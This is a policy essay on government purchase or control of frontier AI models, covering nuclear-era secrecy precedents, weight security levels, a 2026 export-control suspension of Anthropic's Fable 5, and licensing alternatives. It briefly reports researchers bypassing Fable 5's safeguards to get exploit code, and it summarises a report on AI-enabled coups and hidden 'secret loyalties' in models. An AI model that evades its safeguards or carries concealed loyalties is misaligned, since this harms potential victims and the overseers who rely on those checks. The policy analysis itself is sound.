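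The government's control over the atomic industry at home came mostly from other parts of the 1946 act. Only the government could produce fissionable material, and nobody could manufacture the equipment for it without a licence, so an inventor with a valid patent on a better uranium plant could not have built the plant or sold it to a private customer. Newman and Miller, who had helped to draft the act, conclude that denying such an inventor a patent took away "nothing of practical value".

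The act also restricted information about atomic weapons regardless of who owned or had produced it, and the penalty for passing it on could be death in the worst cases. Secrecy laws deter people who fear prosecution, but they did not deter Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. Fences and guards did not stop him either, because he was allowed to be inside. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

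Shortages of materials and facilities probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than any of these. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet engineers needed uranium, reactors and chemical plants. They had little ore at first, while the United States and Britain were buying what they could from the Belgian Congo. Yuli Khariton, one of the bomb's chief designers, later recalled that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year.

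*Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein's fuller study, judges patents "inadequate, if not unnecessary" as a way to control nuclear weapons, but only in hindsight. In 1942 no law regulated atomic energy, and patents and contracts were the tools officials had. Ownership was useful mainly as a stopgap until Congress passed a stronger law.

This comparison is discouraging for a government buying AI. Fuchs's notes were instructions that the Soviet Union needed four years and a new industry to turn into a weapon. Model weights are already the finished product, so a thief who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model.

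### Secrecy orders today

The Invention Secrecy Act, which became law in early 1952, made the wartime system permanent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, the government can impose these orders on inventions it neither owns nor controls.

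A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. Some orders have lasted for decades. Wellerstein found a patent that the Manhattan Project applied for in September 1945, on testing nickel parts, probably for uranium enrichment. The government lifted the order in 2003, and the Patent Office granted the patent in 2004, after the inventor had died.

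The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, compiled from Patent Office figures, counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The government had imposed 356 that fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. A year later the total was 6,543, according to both *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. The latter also reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted, which accounts for the increase. Most orders do not concern independent inventors, who received 18 of those imposed in fiscal 2025 and none in 2024.

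An inventor can claim compensation for the harm an order causes, and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor files the claim with the agency that asked for the order, not the Patent Office, as BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 120* explains. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. As with Fermi's claim, the hard part is proving the loss, since the inventor has to show what customers would have paid for an invention that was kept secret from them.

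Secrecy orders can be imposed only when someone applies for a patent, so they do not cover ideas that inventors keep private or publish without applying. (American inventors generally cannot avoid the orders by applying abroad first, because they need a licence to do so.) Frontier developers keep most of what a government would want to buy as trade secrets, so secrecy orders barely affect it.

After a purchase, the government could itself file secret patent applications on the methods, as the Manhattan Project did. These might help it defeat a later claim from another American inventor, but they would not stop a competitor from using the same method in the meantime.

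Classification would be more useful. Under the rules President Obama issued in 2009, the government can classify information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Buying a model's weights and methods could therefore bring them under anti-leak laws that do not cover an ordinary company's files. This is one of the better arguments for ownership over a contract that leaves everything with the company. But classification would cover only the purchased material, so a competitor that developed the same method independently could still publish it.

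A law restricting AI research no matter who did it, like the one for atomic weapons, would face constitutional objections as a restraint on speech. The government faced these objections in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had worked largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

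### How a purchased model could leak

The simplest risk is that too many people have a copy, and at least two models have leaked this way without any hacking. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone put them online within about a week. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

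Access inside the laboratory creates the same risk. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. These figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the example shows why reducing the number of people with access is worth considerable inconvenience.

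Large models are slow to steal if the computers that hold them can send out only a little data each day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing. The limit could be much lower for a model that the government is withholding, since it serves no customers, and at a tenth of a gigabyte a day the theft would take 27 years.

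No such limit protects training methods, because a useful finding may fit in a sentence. An engineer with a good memory could take such a finding without copying any files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing secrets about the company's AI computers. He allegedly pasted them into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. *The New York Times* reported the same year that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and read employees' conversations about the technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. If the conversations covered which experiments had worked, that information could have been valuable on its own.

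### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the standard scale for protecting weights. It identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
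|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional working for a few weeks, who attacks many targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Laboratories can make progress on the lower levels with fairly ordinary measures, such as keeping the weights in fewer places and hiring people to try to break in. The upper levels require much more, including hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs and strict isolation from the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take years and require help from the national security agencies.

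A government that bought a model because it was dangerous would presumably want level 4 or 5 security. By buying the model, it would show every foreign intelligence service that the model was worth a top-priority operation, so security that was adequate before the purchase might no longer be enough.

RAND did not grade individual companies, and outsiders depend heavily on what the companies say about themselves. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework from that year recommended roughly level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These targets do not show how well either company's security would withstand an attack.

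The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, compared eight companies in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind better grades than xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. But the grades combine many safety practices, so they are weak evidence of whether any of the eight could keep its weights from a foreign state. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it gave the security of its weights as one reason, which suggests that even a company with one of the better grades is not satisfied with its security.

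Moving the weights to a government site would not necessarily keep them secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency. A month later attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The agency has some of the best security specialists in the world, and the tools, like model weights, were software that could do damage once someone else had a copy.

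### What to secure on the day of purchase

The government should have its protections ready before it signs. A listed company generally has to disclose an important agreement within four business days, and employees may hear of it sooner. Anyone who wanted to keep a copy would then have a reason to make one immediately.

At the moment of signing, the government would need control of:

- Every copy of the weights, including backups, smaller versions made for cheaper use, and the copies saved during training. Cloud providers, outside testers and early customers may hold some of these.
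- The passwords and keys that open those copies, so that officials can cancel all of them and issue new ones to a short list of people.
- The code, training data and records of experiments, together with the internal discussions in which engineers explain what worked.
- The logs of who has copied or downloaded any of this, which may show whether a copy has already left.

Officials would have to preserve the logs before deleting copies, since deletion could destroy evidence of an earlier theft. They could also borrow the Manhattan District's rule on final payments and hold back part of the price until the seller had accounted for every copy, though this would not uncover copies the seller did not know about.

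Preventing staff from revealing secrets is harder than securing files. People leaving Los Alamos had to declare that they had made no unrecorded inventions, which protected the government's ownership, but they still knew what they had learned. An AI laboratory's engineers can sign new confidentiality agreements, and bonuses may persuade some to stay. But if the government classified the methods, many engineers could not legally continue their work until they had security clearances, which often take months. Many are foreign citizens, who usually cannot get a clearance. Strictly enforcing this requirement from the first day could drive out the people who know most of the secrets.

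Nationality is a poor guide to who will leak. The United States classed Enrico Fermi as an enemy alien for much of 1942, yet he kept its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who became a British citizen that year, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Giving foreign engineers supervised, temporary access to the parts they already know would be better than driving them to competitors.

The inventory itself needs protection. Senators were uneasy to learn in 1946 that the Patent Office held applications describing the atomic bomb, even though only a few people could open the safes. If officials gathered a laboratory's scattered methods into one clear document, so that appraisers could price them or a new team could use them, they would also make the methods easier to steal.

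### What a purchase cannot make secret

Competitors already have some of the knowledge behind any frontier model from published research, open-weight models, former employees and distillation, and a buyout cannot make that knowledge secret again. The War Office was in a similar position with the Brennan torpedo, whose patent was already public. Before agreeing a price, a government should check how much of the seller's technology competitors already know, and it should not pay for exclusive use of that part.

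It may be impossible to rule out that someone stole a copy of the weights before the sale, since a laboratory with incomplete logs might not have noticed. The buyer could ask the seller to guarantee that no copy had leaked and to refund part of the price if one appeared, but a refund would not make the weights secret again.

Announcing a purchase also reveals information. Lavender expected the first atomic explosion to set engineers thinking, because it proved that a bomb was possible. Days after Hiroshima, the US government itself published the Smyth Report, a general account of the methods that had worked. If a government announced that it had bought a model because the model could break into well-defended computers, competitors would learn that the ability was within reach and worth looking for in their own systems. A vaguer announcement would reveal less, though competitors could still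 infer something from the size of the payment.

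## Deciding who controls release, and whether ownership is needed

A government that has bought a model and kept it secure still has to decide who may use it, starting with its own agencies. The case for a buyout assumes that officials will be more cautious than the developer, but in a public dispute in early 2026, the US government was less cautious than Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

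Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models for classified work. It accepted lawful national-security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Anthropic refused. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage military systems. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that by June the two sides were fighting over the designation in federal courts in Washington and California. The administration denied retaliating unlawfully.

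Huddleston and DeHaven object that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier. One was available, as OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive research group. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the episode as part of a wider attempt to regain control of frontier AI through economic coercion, with little use of regulation.

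The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government, and it is uncomfortable for a private company to decide which lawful military operations its country may carry out. But "lawful" is a weak limit. Commercial brokers can sell agencies some personal data that the agencies would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The main American restriction on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite.

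Anthropic could refuse because it still controlled the model. If the government had owned the weights and code, its engineers could have trained the model to stop refusing, and the company would have had nothing left to withhold. A seller could write the two exceptions into the purchase contract, but a court would be reluctant to interrupt a military operation to enforce them.

The same government was more cautious about other people's use of AI than about its own. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to set up early government testing of models with dangerous computer-security abilities. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes how, three days later, he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model,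 to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Under the 2 June order, the NSA's director also decides which models are powerful enough to need special handling. An agency that both uses such models and makes that decision has good reasons to keep a dangerous model from others, but few to limit its own use of it.

### Owning and regulating the same company

Critics objected to the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies. Huddleston and DeHaven think a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of a company the government partly owns, and that officials who buy software may favour that company over its competitors. If a delay cost Anthropic $30 billion in long-run value, as in the earlier pricing example, a government that owned half the company would lose $15 billion by requiring the delay.

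The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, focuses mainly on competition in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It argues that once the government owns part of an industry, officials have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support before anyone knows which will turn out best. It recommends broad taxes or generally applicable regulation instead. Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, adds that public money would push companies towards politically safe decisions, and that taxpayers would have to rescue any that grew too big to fail. He sees OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake as a warning, because large companies already shape rules in their own favour.

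David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, is more worried about political power. In posts quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), he warns of "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI that could watch citizens, rewrite history and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour.

The financial objection is persuasive against shareholdings but weaker against buying one model to withhold it. A government that earns nothing from the model it bought loses no revenue by waiting. It has a different conflict of interest, since officials who spent billions on a model they thought was dangerous will not want to discover that it was harmless. Bloomberg's point about politically safe decisions can count for or against a purchase. A buyer worried about safety wants a company to take fewer risks, but a minister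 may consider it politically safer to release a model quickly than to be blamed for falling behind China.

Sacks's objection is harder to answer because it applies to any arrangement that gives officials control of a very capable model. It also becomes more serious as models improve. But refusing ownership would not remove the danger, since the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning any shares in it.

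### Independent commissioners and public laboratories

Supporters of public ownership usually reply that Congress can separate the people who hold the asset from the people who judge its safety. The Sanders bill would give the votes to commissioners with fixed terms. A law could also require them to put public safety ahead of financial return and publish the reasons for each decision.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both properly. In 1974, nearly three decades after creating the commission, Congress abolished it, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research to another agency. This suggests that a statute can reduce such a conflict of interest, and an AI buyout should assign promotion and safety regulation to separate agencies from the start. Even then,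 the courts might let presidents dismiss commissioners who disagreed with them.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want to go further and turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if they fail as businesses. They would divide each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become utilities with regulated prices, perhaps owned by cities or regions.

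They argue that public laboratories could cooperate on training instead of competing as companies do now, and could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. This would address the domestic commercial race more directly than buying models one at a time. They also propose cutting researchers' pay to civil-service levels and letting anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. That may be fair to taxpayers, but it would work against a purchase made for safety, because it would drive researchers to any private laboratories that remained.

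Their proposal also assumes that the government can be trusted with what it owns. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Its recommendations for developers and governments include:

- published rules for how the models behave, including a refusal to help anyone take power illegally;
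- independent checks for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group;
- access to the most capable models for several independent bodies, so that no single office has a monopoly on them;
- technical staff in the legislature as well as the executive, who can understand what the project is doing;
- military AI from more than one supplier, with no individual in command of enough of it to stage a coup.

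The Center for American Progress would add disclosure to Congress, court review and a possible congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. These checks depend on outsiders being able to see what the government is doing. But a buyer wants to give as few people as possible access to the weights, so it would have to clear inspectors from Congress and the courts in advance and let them test the model without copying it.

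### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government removed a frontier model from the market without buying anything. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to deny access to the model to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities.

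The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

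Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had classified information that it lacked. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order kept little from attackers, who could have done the same things with models still on sale. Officials could reasonably have wanted time to check a report about such a capable model. Giving the company no written explanation is harder to defend, because Anthropic could not fix a fault that nobody had properly described to it.

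Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

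Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Although some of this continued earlier work, it is much of the cooperation a buyout is supposed to secure, and the government got it without paying. A company that cooperates because it fears another order may be less frank than one with a contract it likes, but this still weakens the argument that a government has to pay for such help.

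### What the order cost

The government paid Anthropic nothing, and the company and its customers bore the losses in June. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued because it had employees in Canada who used the model. If a new model earns its developer an extra $3 billion in its first quarter, as in the earlier pricing example, a 19-day withdrawal costs the developer about $600 million.

The lasting damage to Anthropic seems to have been small. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated Anthropic's value 90 days ahead, during the ban and again after it. The pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion once the ban ended, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These numbers come from one forecaster, but Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing in November is consistent with them.

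The intervention mainly damaged the state's reputation. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off an American model on a Friday evening. According to the Cairo Review, such interventions are likely to make open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. Sacks similarly warned later that month that restricting access to the best American models departed from Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A government becomes less able to limit dangerous AI if its orders drive users to models it cannot restrict.

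### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

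Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners everywhere, whatever they were doing with the model, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

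The larger difficulty is that answering a question over the internet may not export anything. Giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the owner "releases" it to that person. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside these controls. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

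The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can distil any model they can query, so access does transfer part of the technology. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from them. The comparison is fair, but distillation is now a much more practical way to copy than this kind of reverse engineering.

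Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided the matter. The order worked for 19 days despite its doubtful legal theory, which is often long enough when only a few weeks' delay is needed. A company facing a permanent ban would have far more reason to fight it.

The case for applying export controls would be stronger if a developer tried to send the weights themselves abroad, since the weights are the technology. But the controls generally don't cover weights that are already published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticised a short-lived Biden administration rule on weights for this reason, predicting that it would encourage other countries to turn to open models, with China as the main supplier.

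The order also cut off American users only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that had already checked its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. If laboratories introduce such checks, a similar order will be much less effective at withdrawing a model from the domestic market.

### Voluntary access before release

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a gentler procedure. Officials test a model's computer-security abilities in secret and decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the government and developer choose together. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation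 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, and other developers noticed. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Center often criticises Trump, but its description fits what happened to GPT-5.6.

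Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with other governments. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly admit one political party to the list of trusted partners and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while approving its competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the framework is unpublished.

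The framework has other gaps as a safety measure. Its threshold concerns computer security, so a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help design a pathogen might not meet it. The framework does not restrict open-weight models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need.

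Government control over release, like a purchased veto, does not restrict the laboratory's own work. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, a post by Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI could work on the next version while the public waited for this one. Mowshowitz puts the American lead at about nine months and calculates that a two-month release process would reduce it to seven. That reduction is tolerable in exchange for better testing, but it applies only to the models the public can use.

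### Amodei's proposals

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would regulate more of what happens inside the laboratories. It has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training and impose waiting periods like those Lifland modelled, perhaps of 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers impractical and undesirable.

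The biggest difference between these proposals and the June framework is the power to block training. It would apply before a dangerous model existed, so there would be no weights to steal and no finished product for the company to demand payment for. It is also harder to use well, because officials can test a finished model but would have to predict an untrained model's abilities from the planned computing power, the methods and the behaviour of its predecessors. They would sometimes block harmless training or allow dangerous training.

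Anthropic had already proposed a federal authority to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That plan would also require companies to hire independent evaluators, with a system for assigning them so that a company could not pick the most lenient. The same system would work for assigning the testers who decide whether a seller in a buyout has kept its promises.

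*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows every company helps the leader stay ahead and may be expensive for newcomers. But limits on internal use would restrict Anthropic more than most companies, since it has some of the strongest models. Congress could also exempt small developers until their models passed a danger threshold.

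Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to change the prospects for AI legislation. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A buyout on the scale discussed here would face the same obstacle, because it would need funding from Congress and the president's signature.

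### Comparing the tools

Limits on computing are the other main alternative to ownership. A government could cap the computing used in a single training run or in all of a company's research, and enforce the cap with audits like those a buyer would use on a seller. It could also restrict chip exports, as the United States has done with China since 2022. Frontier training is easier to detect than a copied file because it needs large buildings full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

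The table compares the five approaches for a US government. The entries are rough judgements, and the costs are only those to the government, not to companies or users.

| Tool | Cost | Speed | Legal risk | Reach abroad | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | About $4 billion to delay one model by six months; over $2 trillion for a leading company | Weeks with a willing seller; perhaps years if Congress has to force the sale | Low by agreement, high by compulsion | Foreign developers that are willing and allowed to sell | Every developer that has not sold |
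| Shareholding | Little if companies give the shares; hundreds of billions of dollars for half of one leading company | Months or years | High for a forced transfer | The company's own foreign business | Product decisions that managers make without a vote |
| Licensing | Staff and testing | Slow to enact, then weeks for each model | Moderate, mainly over free speech | Foreign companies that serve American customers | Foreign releases and, unless the law covers it, internal use |
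| Export controls | Officials' time | Hours | High for remote access, lower for weights | Foreign users of American models | Foreign models, published weights and most domestic use |
| Limits on computing | Inspectors and monitoring | Months for chip exports; longer for a new domestic law | Moderate | Countries that depend on American chip technology | Existing models and better training methods |

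A purchase is by far the most expensive of these options, and it applies only to the sellers, whereas a licensing law applies to every developer that wants to operate in the country, including those founded after Congress passes it. Export controls were the fastest in practice, but the June order shows how much that speed can depend on skipping the explanation and consultation that would make a decision easier to trust.

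Licensing would therefore be a better basis for controlling domestic releases, with limits on computing power to slow research that release rules don't cover. Congress could also let officials temporarily suspend a model in an emergency, provided they gave written reasons within a few days and a court could review those reasons. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic asked for a similar statutory process, one that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

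### When a purchase adds something

A licensing system can discourage companies from looking for dangers and reporting them. Suppose a laboratory's new model can attack power grids. If the laboratory discovers this and tells the regulator, it may lose billions in sales. If it stops testing before it finds out, it can truthfully say that it found nothing. Inspectors inside the company would reduce this temptation. The government could also reduce it by covering part of the loss when a developer reports a danger promptly and has to withhold the model as a result.

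The payment should be less than the full loss, so that nobody profits from building a dangerous model, and should fall to zero if inspectors find the danger first. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost a developer $4.2 billion. If the government paid $2.5 billion for an honest report, the developer would still lose $1.7 billion but would have much less reason to hide the problem. A company that obeyed the law but had to stop because of a sudden new rule would have a similar claim to compensation on grounds of fairness.

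A public purchase could also be useful when an AI developer goes bankrupt. The court generally tries to get the most money for creditors, who may care little about who buys the weights. When the American battery maker A123 Systems failed in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it at auction for about $257 million, even though A123 had received large federal grants. The US government reviewed the sale and let it proceed, and an American company bought the part that did defence work.

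A failing AI laboratory would require faster action than a failing battery factory. Security staff might leave, unpaid cloud companies might hold copies of the weights, and several bidders might inspect the methods before any sale. Regulators could block a foreign buyer, but guarding the files in the meantime would still require funding. A government could lend the company enough to keep its security running, in return for control over copies and the right to match the winning bid. The price should also be far lower than for a healthy company, because investors would already have given up on the assets.

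Schneier and Sanders expect this sort of collapse partly because competitors give away models that are nearly as good. In that case, the failed company's public models would hardly be worth withholding, and the government would mostly be rescuing its researchers and computers for public use. A much better candidate for a safety purchase would be a company that failed because it had borrowed too much, but held an unreleased model well ahead of its rivals' models.

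A purchase can also give a government control over a foreign developer's release that its own laws don't provide. The US government can stop a French laboratory from serving American customers, but it can't order the laboratory to withhold its weights from everyone else. With the French government's agreement, it could offer to pay the laboratory to withhold them under a contract that sets the release date. The same offer to a Chinese laboratory would need the Chinese government's consent, which it would probably refuse at any price if it believed the model gave it a military advantage.
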